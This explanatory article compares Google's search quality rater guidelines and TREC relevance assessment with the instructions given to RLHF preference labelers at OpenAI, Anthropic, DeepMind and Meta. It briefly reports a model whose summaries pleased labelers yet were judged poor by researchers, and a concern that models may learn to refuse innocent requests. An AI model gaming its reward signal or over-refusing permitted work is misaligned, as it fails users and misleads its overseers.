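# What search quality rating teaches about writing human feedback guidelines for language models

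## What do search raters and preference labelers do?

Search companies pay people to judge search results against written instructions, a practice called search quality rating. They have done this for decades, mainly to find out whether a change to their ranking software (the programs that decide which results come first) helps or hurts the people searching. Google calls these workers raters and their instructions guidelines. Academic researchers use a similar method at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. Its judges, called assessors, decide which documents answer a given request, and researchers use those decisions to compare search systems.

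Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now pay people for work that looks much like search rating. These labelers compare or grade a model's answers, also under written guidelines, and the developer then trains the model on the results. Anyone writing such guidelines might reasonably look to search, where people have been drafting and revising rater instructions for much longer. Whether that experience transfers depends on the details of the work, especially how the judgments are used.

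### From a query to a launch

A Google rater logs in to a website called the Evaluation Platform and presses a button to get a task. The task shows a query, a locale (a language and a country, such as English in the United States), one or more results, and sometimes a map with the searcher's position. According to Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the 182-page manual for raters, the position matters a great deal for "coffee shops near me" and not at all for "how does gravity work".

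A rater first works out what the searcher wanted, doing some web research if the query is obscure. A rater who still doesn't understand the query can release the task, handing it back without a rating. Google's example of a query that a rater might not understand is "python pandas index like matrix", a programming question. So the ratings on technical queries presumably come from the raters who felt able to give them.

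Raters then assign grades. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, gives the example of the query "carrot cake recipe". The rater opens a recipe page and considers whether the instructions are easy to follow, whether the pictures help, and whether the site has extras such as a calculator for doubling the quantities. The rater also looks elsewhere on the web for signs that the author can cook, such as credentials, mentions on other food sites, and good reviews of earlier recipes.

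Raters record their judgments in two separate grades. The Needs Met rating, from Fails to Meet up to Fully Meets, measures how well the result serves the person searching. The Page Quality rating, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well the page achieves its own purpose and how far a reader can trust it. A result can score high on one and low on the other. In an example from Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview of the program, someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman" and gets a page about a city of that name in Turkey. The result earns Fails to Meet, however good the page is, because almost nobody searching for "batman" in Anaheim wants it.

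Google counted about 16,000 search raters in November 2023, with roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they spoke more than 80 languages. Three years earlier, Sullivan had put the number of raters at more than 10,000. Outside vendors employ the raters. A rater who is unsure how to handle a problem task asks the vendor, so the author of the guidelines may never hear the question. Every rater has to pass a test on the guidelines before starting. Raters are supposed to represent the people of their locale and keep their own tastes and politics out of their ratings.

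Google draws a sample of searches, typically a few hundred, to study one kind of query or one proposed change, and assigns the sample to a group of raters. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, described how the company uses their grades when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against it (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). Google first combines the grades on individual results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into one number for the whole sample. The main number of this kind is information satisfaction, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100 and draws on both the relevance and the reliability of the results.

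Nayak conceded that the value of a point of IS was tricky to define, but said that IS would fall by about half a point if Google dropped Wikipedia from its index altogether. An ordinary adjustment to the ranking must usually change IS by far less than that, so Google needs a measure that can detect small differences. Nayak also told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the search quality team sets goals every year for raising IS, along with goals for a separate page quality measure.

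In side-by-side experiments, raters also compare two sets of results for the same query, one from the current ranking and one with a proposed change, and tell Google which is better and why. *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports that Google ran 124,942 of these experiments and 719,326 search quality tests in 2023. Google also ran 16,871 live experiments, in which it shows the new version to a small share of real users (usually 0.1% at first) and tracks what they click. Engineers, data scientists, and legal and privacy specialists review the results and decide whether to launch the change. They approved 4,781 launches that year.

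Testing has grown faster than launches. In 2019 there were 383,605 quality tests and about 3,600 launches, or about 107 tests per launch. By 2023 there were about 150 tests per launch. These ratios don't give an acceptance rate, because one proposal can go through many tests and some tests only monitor the existing system.

A bad grade for the carrot cake page slightly lowers the score of whichever version of the ranking put it there, rather than pushing the page itself down the results. If enough other grades also lower that score, the reviewers may reject that version, which affects every page on the web whose ranking it would have changed.

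### A TREC test collection

TREC assessors have the narrower goal of establishing which of several search systems ranks documents best. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST slides on information retrieval (IR), Voorhees traced their method to the 1963 Cranfield II experiment. The method needs a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of search requests, and a record of which documents answer which requests. Together these make up a test collection, and each entry in the record is a relevance judgment.

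An assessor first writes a topic, which states what somebody wants to know and what a document must contain to be relevant. For example, the assessor might ask for documents on how falling coffee prices affect small farms, and exclude articles that mention only the price. Research teams then run their search systems on the topic, and each system returns the 1,000 documents it ranks highest.

No one can read all of those, let alone the whole collection, so NIST uses pooling. It takes the top of each list (the first 100 documents in Voorhees's illustration), merges the lists, removes duplicates and sorts the remaining documents by document number, which hides how highly any system ranked them. Forty systems could contribute at most 4,000 documents to the pool, and in practice contribute fewer because good systems find many of the same ones. The assessor reads through the pool and marks each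 document, traditionally as either relevant or not. Documents outside the pool go unread, and the scoring normally treats them as irrelevant.

Evaluators then use the judgments to score each system, often by average precision. Suppose a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth. At first place, one document out of one is relevant, and at fourth place, two out of four are, so the system's average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The mean over all topics determines the system's final rank. Voorhees insisted that only the comparison between systems is meaningful. A system's score changes when a different assessor judges the documents, and scores from different collections are not comparable.

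TREC assessors typically judge documents for requests they wrote themselves, which gives them an advantage over Google's raters, who get a few words typed by a stranger and have to guess the rest. The assessors' task is also simpler, because relevance at TREC has traditionally meant only that a document is on the right topic. They don't have to consider whether the document is trustworthy or whether the reader already saw the same facts in the previous one.

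### A preference pair

A preference labeler's task begins with a prompt, the text a user sends to the model, such as "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" Some prompts come from staff or labelers, and others come from real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information.

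The model produces two answers. Answer A gives a number of days and warns about leaving rice out on the counter, while answer B gives only the number. The labeler reads both, consults the guidelines and picks one, say A. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice as a preference pair. Labelers also grade single answers, much as a search rater grades a page. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that she used a rubric to grade a model's replies in anonymized chats on the platform Outlier, mostly in half-hour blocks, for about $17 to $20 an hour.

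Preference labelers are employed in much the same way as search raters. Thousands of people rate the output of Gemini and of Google's AI-written search summaries through GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, according to a Guardian investigation excerpted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them described having to finish dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI also has thousands of contractors and fired several for having AI do the work. Developers therefore can't always be sure that the preferences they pay for come from humans.

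Search raters and preference labelers both compare results side by side, but their judgments serve different purposes. Google's raters compare the output of two versions of a system so that a committee can choose between the versions. A labeler's two answers often come from the same model, and the developer wants each choice as one of many thousands of examples of what people like.

Those examples go into a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Nobody tells it what the right score is, because labelers recorded only which answer they liked better. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

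P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Here P is the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function (e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the parentheses). The formula gives 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A scores one point higher, and 0.95 if A scores three points higher. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters. A reward score, like a TREC score, is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

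Training adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the recorded choices. Suppose it scores A at 2 and B at 1, which implies a 73% chance that a labeler will choose A. If the labeler chose A, the training step widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose B, the step narrows the gap, and under the usual training rule the adjustment is almost three times as large because the model gave that choice a lower probability. Over many pairs, the size of a gap comes to reflect how consistently labelers prefer one sort of answer to another. The formula doesn't include who the labeler was, so it cannot distinguish two people with firmly opposed tastes from two people who can hardly tell the answers apart.

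The last step trains the language model. It writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. Labelers never see most of these answers, so their judgments affect the scores only through what the reward model learned from the preference pairs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

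### How to put a number on agreement

Search raters, assessors and labelers all sometimes disagree with one another, and studies report this disagreement in several ways that are easy to confuse. One example illustrates most of them. Suppose two judges read the same 100 documents. Both call 30 relevant and both call 50 irrelevant. They disagree on the other 20, of which each judge calls a different 10 relevant.

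Raw agreement is the share of documents on which the two raters gave the same verdict, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Overlap leaves out the documents that both rejected. It is the number that both called relevant (30) divided by the number that at least one called relevant (50), or 0.60.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Each judge called 40% of the documents relevant, so two people labeling at random in those proportions would both say "relevant" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "irrelevant" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). They would agree on 52% of the documents without reading any of them. Kappa is the judges' agreement beyond that level divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond it. The judges agreed on 80% of the documents, so kappa is (0.80 - 0.52) / (1 - 0.52), or about 0.58.

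The choice of measure matters because easy documents can raise raw agreement and kappa. Suppose we add 900 documents that are obviously off the subject, and both judges reject every one. Raw agreement rises to 0.98 and kappa to about 0.74, although the judges still disagree just as much about the hard documents. Overlap stays at 0.60. Since most documents are irrelevant to most searches, high raw agreement in search may mostly reflect easy rejections. Preference pairs include no large set of easy rejections, so they don't have this problem, and overlap has no natural meaning for them. If each of two labelers picks the first answer half the time, chance alone produces agreement of 0.50, and a raw agreement of 0.80 corresponds to a kappa of 0.60.

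Kendall's tau measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. If one assessor's judgments rank five search systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another's rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the two lists agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs and disagree on one. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (9 - 1) / 10 = 0.8. Identical lists give 1 and exactly reversed lists give -1. Swapping the top two systems lowers tau as much as swapping the bottom two, so a high tau doesn't guarantee that the lists agree on which system is best.

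Kappa and overlap measure how much assessors agree about documents, while Kendall's tau measures how similarly their judgments rank the search systems. Two assessors can disagree about many documents and still produce judgments that rank the systems in nearly the same order.

### Measuring a system and training it

That possibility is reassuring only if the judgments are used to rank systems. When ratings are used to measure a system, it stays the same until someone reads the score and decides what to do, but in training, software changes the system to fit the ratings. A careless grade in a measurement makes an average less accurate, and reviewers will weigh that average with other evidence, whereas a careless grade in training data becomes one of the examples the system learns from.

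NIST collects relevance judgments to measure systems, while model developers collect preference pairs mostly to train on. Developers also commonly hold some pairs back to check how well the reward model predicts choices it has not seen. Google uses search ratings for both measurement and training. In 2020 Sullivan described ratings only as a way to measure how well search was working. By 2023 Google was adding that ratings also improve its systems by supplying positive and negative examples of search results, and it tells raters much the same in its 2025 manual. Ratings can therefore help shape the software that ranks pages, though Google has consistently said that no single rating moves a page up or down.

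## What does Google's manual tell its raters?

Ratings are useful to Google only if thousands of raters share roughly the same idea of a good result, and the *General Guidelines* are Google's attempt to write that idea down. The edition dated September 11, 2025 was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on a search marketing blog. The first part of the manual covers Page Quality, the second explains how to work out what a searcher wants, and the third covers Needs Met.

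### Grading a page

A Page Quality task gives the rater a web address and no query. The rater first works out the page's purpose, because the grade measures how well the page achieves it. Google doesn't prefer one purpose to another, as long as the page exists to help people. Its examples of Highest quality include a film student's video about his mother's cat, and an error page with a cartoon on it from a magazine known for its cartoons.

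The rater then checks for harm and deception. A page that fails this check gets Lowest whatever its other merits, even if it belongs to a government or a university. Raters who strongly suspect a scam should give Lowest and leave the site without waiting for proof. They should consider the most vulnerable people who might see the page, not only the average visitor. But a page doesn't deserve Lowest merely for being one-sided or distasteful. False election dates count as harmful, while a mistake about a celebrity's height is too trivial to count.

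If the page passes, the rater turns to its main content, the part that directly serves its purpose, not navigation links or advertisements. The rater is supposed to use the page as a visitor would, which can mean playing a game or putting a product in the shopping cart. Raters look for effort, originality, and talent or skill, and on informational pages they also check accuracy. Effort means human work, so building a translation service counts, but running thousands of existing pages through translation software without checking them does not.

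Google described the same four qualities in October 2026 on a public help page for website owners, and Schwartz (2026) reproduced the text in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. The text is blunter about AI. Google now lists using generative AI to produce large amounts of text without oversight as an example of little or no effort, and crediting other sources doesn't make up for it. Google asks for less skill, noting that a person who has found a new way to clear snow from a driveway needs no special expertise to write about it.

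Raters can't watch a page being made, so they judge effort by its visible signs. In *Content Effort*, Shepard (2026) recalls having to evaluate effort on every page he scored as a Google rater, and argues that Google estimates it from the evidence visible on the page.

Next the rater researches the reputation of the website and, if someone else wrote the content, of the author. Google teaches raters to use searches like "ibm -site:ibm.com", which finds pages about IBM that aren't on IBM's own site. When a site's claims about itself conflict with reputable independent sources, the rater should believe the independent sources. In one example, a store selling children's jungle gyms looks respectable, but the rater finds a news article about fraud and reviews from customers who paid and received nothing. If the rater finds no information about a small site's reputation, that counts neither for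 nor against the site.

Raters use all of this to judge what Google calls E-E-A-T, for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means having used or lived through the thing in question, expertise means knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being a source people go to for the topic. Trust, which covers accuracy, honesty and safety, matters most. Google gives the example of a highly experienced swindler whom everyone regards as the leading authority on running scams. The swindler's pages still have low E-E-A-T because the pages are untrustworthy.

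How much trust a page needs depends on its topic. Google applies stricter standards to pages on topics that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society, and calls these "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, the weather forecast might, and the winners of a music award don't. For doubtful cases, raters can ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends.

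A page on a Your Money or Your Life (YMYL) topic can be trustworthy even if its writer isn't an expert. For example, liver cancer patients can describe how they are coping with treatment, as long as what they write is safe and consistent with what experts agree on. Information about the treatment options and how long patients live under each is best left to experts. The manual tells raters to give the Lowest rating to a highly inexpert page on a YMYL topic.

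The rater records the overall grade on a slider with nine positions, made up of five named grades and the half steps between them. Google tells raters not to agonize over the choice. A rater unsure between two grades should choose the lower, and one unsure among three should choose the middle. Choosing the lower of two makes the grades slightly too low overall, but this matters little when Google compares two versions of its ranking, because the same rule applies to both.

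### Working out what the searcher wants

For Needs Met, raters judge a result against a query, and queries are often vague. Google sorts them by what the user is trying to do. A user with a Know query wants information. If most people would agree on the answer and it fits in a sentence or two, the query is Know Simple, as with "barack obama height" but not "barack obama". A user with a Do query wants to accomplish something, such as paying a parking ticket. With a Website query, the user wants a particular site, and with a Visit-in-Person query, somewhere to go. Someone who types "Walmart" could want the website or the nearest store, and raters should allow for both.

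Words can also have several meanings, which raters rank by likelihood. The dominant meaning, if there is one, is what most people have in mind. Common meanings rank below it, followed by minor ones that are still reasonable, unlikely ones, and "no chance" meanings that almost nobody intends. For "apple" in the United States, the computer company is dominant, the fruit is common, and a city of that name is unlikely. An overheated pet is a "no chance" meaning of "hot dog".

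These labels limit the grade a result can receive:

| Needs Met grade | What earns it | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query has one specific target, and this result satisfies almost everyone | "amazon": the Amazon website |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a dominant, common or reasonable minor meaning | "trestle bridge": pictures of trestle bridges |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for one of those meanings, but less satisfying | "emperor penguin": a 14-second video of a chick walking to an adult |
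| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for one of those meanings, or helpful for an unlikely one | "hot dog": a page about an obscure 1984 film called *Hot Dog* |
| Fails to Meet | Unhelpful to almost everyone, for example because it is wrong or off the subject | "german cars": the homepage of Subaru, a Japanese company |

Most queries can't have a Fully Meets result. No single page could satisfy everyone who types "knitting", since some want patterns and others want videos. Highly Meets is therefore usually the top grade, and many results for one query can earn it. A result for a less common but reasonable meaning of the query can earn it too, because Google wants the results page to serve people who meant different things.

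A query's likely meaning also depends on place and time. Near Austin, Texas, "verbena" may refer to a popular restaurant, but in Flint, Michigan, it refers only to the plant. Raters should assume that people want current information unless the query indicates otherwise. For "los angeles traffic", a report from the day before is useless. Age matters much less for Page Quality, so an old article in a reputable newspaper's archive can keep a high Page Quality grade while getting a low one for Needs Met.

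### One query on both scales

Suppose somebody in Jacksonville, Florida, searches for "target". Google assumes the person wants either the retailer's website or a nearby store. One result is Target's homepage. Its Page Quality is High to High+, because shoppers trust the site and it has a good reputation. It is also very satisfying for people who want to shop online. Its natural grade is Highly Meets, because Google doesn't give Fully Meets to a result that serves only one of two strong intents.

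Another result is Target's page for finding a store. Its Page Quality is even better, at High+ to Highest, because Target is the best authority on where its stores are. The page would be very helpful to people who want to visit a store, so it should also be rated about Highly Meets.

The last result is a page on Target's website for one type of women's pants. The page is as trustworthy as the homepage and gets the same Page Quality rating, High to High+. But hardly anyone who types "target" wants those pants. Google considers this meaning of the query somewhere between unlikely and no chance, so the page can only get Slightly Meets or Fails to Meet.

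In one example from Google's manual, the query "how many octaves on a guitar" returns a result that displays the number of octaves on a piano and links to a helpful page about pianos. The page earns Medium+ to High for quality, but the result fails outright because it is useless to someone asking about guitars.

A relevant result can still be unhelpful if the page's quality is low, and a high Page Quality grade doesn't make a useless result helpful. For example, an article on the symptoms of dehydration is exactly on topic for somebody who searches for those symptoms, but it is unhelpful if its author shows no sign of medical expertise and the advice might be dangerous. Google makes an exception for people who clearly ask for a particular website. They should get that site, and it earns Fully Meets however bad it is.

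Keeping two grades makes the ratings easier to interpret. If raters gave one overall grade, the pants page and the dubious medical article might both get a poor one. An engineer reading the scores then couldn't tell whether the ranking software had matched the query badly or ranked an unreliable source too highly, and those faults need different fixes.

### A specification with examples

Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, described the guidelines as "our product spec" when he testified in the antitrust case. A product specification sets out what a product should do, so that engineers know what to build and testers know what to check. It doesn't explain how the product works, which is why John Mueller of Google could point out in May 2026, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), that the manual is not a guide to search ranking.

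Nayak's phrase fits because in several places Google decides what search ought to do rather than asking raters to predict what most people want. Raters must treat the query "breast" as a question about health or anatomy, even though Google concedes that many people who type such words may want pornography. They must also take the misspelled query "micheal jordan" at face value. Many people have that name, so Google treats the basketball player Michael Jordan as an unlikely meaning. Most people who type the name that way probably do want the basketball player, but a written rule at least lets two raters who would have guessed differently give the same answer.

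Google illustrates every grade on both scales with worked examples, each with a short explanation. The most useful examples explain why a result didn't get the next grade up. For "trader joes" in Charlotte, North Carolina, a map of the grocery chain's three local stores gets only Highly Meets because some people want the website, and the website gets the same grade because people who want a store have to look for the address. A rater given only the definition of Fully Meets would have to work that out.

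But examples become outdated. The 2025 edition still illustrates freshness with Los Angeles traffic on August 7, 2012. Examples can also conflict with the rules they are meant to explain. Google instructs raters that when a person wants a specific piece of information and the result doesn't provide it, the result must get Fails to Meet, not Slightly Meets. Yet the examples of Slightly Meets include a result for "djokovic fastest serve speed" that gives only "over 200 km/h", and Google acknowledges that it doesn't directly provide the fact. A result for the length of the film *Oppenheimer*, in which an actor guesses that it runs almost three hours, gets Fails to Meet. A rater who follows the written rule and one who reasons from the tennis example could both cite the manual and still grade the same vague answer differently.

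Raters use flags to record facts about a result that don't belong on either scale. They flag pornography, foreign-language pages and pages that didn't load, and in some tasks they also flag upsetting or offensive content. The flags don't depend on the query. If somebody in the United States searches for "baidu.com", the Chinese search engine's homepage gets both Fully Meets and the foreign language flag. Without the flag, a rater might lower the grade to show that most Americans couldn't read the page.

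Section 0.2 of the manual tells raters to represent people in their locale rather than themselves. A rater who dislikes a page therefore has to predict whether those people would find it helpful, and never learns whether the prediction was right.

Google accounts for at least one way that raters differ from the people they represent. Raters in Korea have to know English to use the manual, but many people in Korea can't read it. Google therefore tells these raters to treat an English Wikipedia article about Barack Obama as unhelpful for a Korean query, even though they might learn just as much from it as from the Korean article. Raters can correct for this difference by following a simple rule, but differences of taste or politics are harder to correct for because raters may not notice them.

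Google repeatedly tells raters to use their judgment and admits that the Page Quality instructions don't cover everything. It tells them to rate a page High or Low if they truly believe it is that quality, even if the manual doesn't mention their reason, and to explain the rating in a comment box. This allows for unusual pages and gives Google a way to find out what the manual has left out.

### Why Google keeps revising it

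Google kept the manual confidential at first, but copies leaked so often that it decided to publish it, according to Search Engine Roundtable. It released an abridged version in 2013 and the full manual in 2015. By then people did much of their searching on phones, and Google designed the 2015 edition, including the Needs Met scale, around phone users.

Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* says that some later revisions address problems the company has found in its search results. The 2018 edition followed two years of public criticism over hoaxes and false news online. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its search quality rating guidelines* reported that raters now had to consider whether a page had a beneficial purpose, and to research the reputation of its author as well as that of the website.

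In July 2022 Google changed how its manual defines "Your Money or Your Life" topics. Earlier editions relied heavily on subject categories, such as finance and shopping. The new edition, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters guidelines updated today*, focused on topics that need a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm. Buying pencils is shopping but is very unlikely to harm anyone, and Google now lists pencils among its examples of topics that don't qualify. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* reported that Google also rewrote the manual to suit every type of device, removing the emphasis on phones, and made clear that harmful pages can occur on any type of website.

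The first E in E-E-A-T, for experience, also dates from 2022, according to Fiercesite's *Google's 2023 Search Quality Rater Guidelines Update*. The earlier formula, E-A-T, had no separate heading for what an author had learned by using a product or living with an illness. In November 2023 Google simplified the definitions of the Needs Met grades and added guidance on forums and short videos. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines update* (2023) described none of these changes as a major shift.

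Google revised the manual in March 2024 to accompany an update to its spam defenses, and again in January 2025 to align the Low and Lowest grades more closely with its spam policies. The January revision also added guidance on minor meanings of queries. It lengthened the manual from 170 pages to 181, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025).

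TheGuideX counts three kinds of spam that were new to the manual in 2025: mass-producing pages of little value, buying lapsed web addresses to exploit their old reputations, and placing material on respected websites to benefit from those sites' standing. Generative AI had made mass production much cheaper, and Google now defined the technology for raters. The fairly neutral definition describes generative AI as a helpful tool that people can misuse, so a rater shouldn't mark a page down simply because its author used AI.

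In September 2025 Google updated the definitions of YMYL topics and added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Google told Search Engine Land that this was a "minor update" with small clarifications (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*).

Even modest revisions to the manual make old and new ratings harder to compare. After the January 2025 revision, a mass-produced page might have dropped from Low to Lowest even if its text hadn't changed. Anyone comparing its ratings from before and after would need to know which edition each rater had used, or they could mistake the change in instructions for a decline in the page's quality.

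## What are preference labelers told?

The first instructions for preference labelers were far shorter than Google's manual. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave labelers an article and several summaries and asked them to pick the best summary. The researchers described a good summary as useful and understandable on its own. Labelers often disagreed with the researchers' choices, and a model trained on the labelers' choices wrote summaries that the labelers liked but the researchers considered fairly poor.

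### OpenAI's summary project

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded with longer instructions and much closer supervision. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group.

Labelers compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, concision, and matching the post's style. The researchers gave no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other and told labelers they would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

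One of their hard cases shows why a rule would have been difficult to write. A woman posted that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary covered most of her worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other correctly reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law but left out nearly everything else. The instructions rank essence above accuracy, which favors the first summary, but only four of seven labelers chose it.

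Before they saw the post, labelers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean. Someone who has already read the post can easily overlook an ambiguous phrase, because they know what it is supposed to mean.

For a separate task, labelers graded single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions for this task are the part that most resembles Google's manual. The researchers described what earns a 1, a 4 and a 7 on each scale, and included several summaries with their own grades and explanations. A summary with any invented detail, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. This made it unclear when to give a 6, so the instructions referred confused labelers to a list of frequently asked questions.

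Labelers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers wanted the labelers' judgments to match their own. They kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough during paid training, and later fired the weakest.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

Summaries are a narrow task, and OpenAI next wanted models that could follow almost any instruction. It hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so labelers had to infer what a stranger wanted, as search raters do. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

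A labeler read four to nine answers to one prompt, graded each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, then ranked them all. Ranking saves effort because one ordering of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs.

Labelers had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and their instructions gave examples of each. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer says that she didn't, and "It's not totally clear" is not good enough. A harmless answer avoids problems such as abusive language and bad real-world advice.

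These aims can conflict, and OpenAI ranked them differently at different stages. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right amount of refusal depends on the application, and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too. The reward model was therefore trained on choices made under different priorities from those used to evaluate the language model.

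As an exception, the evaluation instructions told labelers to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice or loan applications. For borderline cases, labelers were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That question encourages labelers to rely on their own taste, which Google tells its raters to set aside.

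OpenAI also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what to do.

To select labelers, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well candidates recognized sensitive content, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers set a cutoff of about 75% for agreement but applied it loosely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this design as "extension", in which labelers extend the researchers' judgment to more examples than the researchers could label. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "we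 are aligning to our preferences".

### Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) deliberately asked for less conformity, largely letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, and they hoped a variety of opinions would make up for lighter checking.

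Workers got basic instructions in a pop-up window and could follow a link to a page of worked examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An answer that quotes $317 is terrible, because the model can't look up prices. An answer that simply declines is good, and one that also offers a rough estimate and suggests a search engine is better. On the same page, the researchers told workers to check specific claims, but didn't expect much checking.

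Workers wrote their own side of each conversation, so, like TREC assessors, they knew exactly what they had asked for. At every turn they picked one of two replies. In the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In a separate "red team" task they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* reply. The researchers later recommended against choosing the more harmful reply, because they believed it had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. It also steered conversations toward more harm, so workers rarely got to show what a good recovery would look like.

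DeepMind broke good behavior into 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow instead of relying on labelers' intuition. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) explains that a labeler considered just one rule per conversation, so each rule had to be short and make sense on its own. The labeler tried to get Sparrow to break the rule and then recorded whether it had. One rule forbade medical advice but allowed general questions about biology and medicine. DeepMind consulted an in-house legal expert on its wording.

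In a separate task, labelers picked the best of several replies. DeepMind then trained one reward model on these preferences and another on the rule judgments, and combined their scores with a formula. DeepMind's researchers decided how much usefulness could make up for breaking a rule when they chose the formula, so a labeler checking Sparrow's replies for medical advice didn't have to.

Meta also had labelers judge helpfulness and safety separately. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, using different guidelines for the two, and trained a reward model for each. Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta used these ratings in training, requiring a wider score gap when the chosen answer was significantly better. Anthropic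 had also recorded the strength of preferences, but used it only to drop the weakest ones and counted the rest equally.

In the safety task, Meta's labelers chose the safest answer. Ideally, an answer would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. Meta left out every pair in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer answers. Those judgments therefore had no influence on the model, even when the labeler honestly thought the unsafe answer was better.

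### How the instructions compare with Google's

| | Google's manual | OpenAI summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 | Sparrow, 2022 | Llama 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 182 pages | Excerpts published | About a page in the published excerpt | Pop-up and a page of examples | 23 short rules | Summary published |
| Purpose | Measure search quality; supply training examples | Train and evaluate | Train and evaluate, with different priorities | Train and compare models | Train and evaluate | Train reward models |
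| Scales | Two | One for comparing, four for grading | One, plus yes-or-no questions and a ranking | One per task | Choice of best reply; yes or no on a rule | One of four steps, plus a safety label |
| Examples per grade | Several, with reasons | 1, 4 and 7 described; several graded summaries | Examples of good behavior, not of grades | Commented answers to sample prompts | 5 to 10 practice tasks with explanations | None published |
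| Ambiguous requests | Rank meanings by likelihood | Does not arise | Infer the intent, or skip | Labeler wrote the request | Reply may ask for clarification | Labeler wrote the request |
| Labeler's own taste | Set aside | Match the researchers | Helps settle borderline cases | Central | Decides preferences, not rules | Limited by the criteria |
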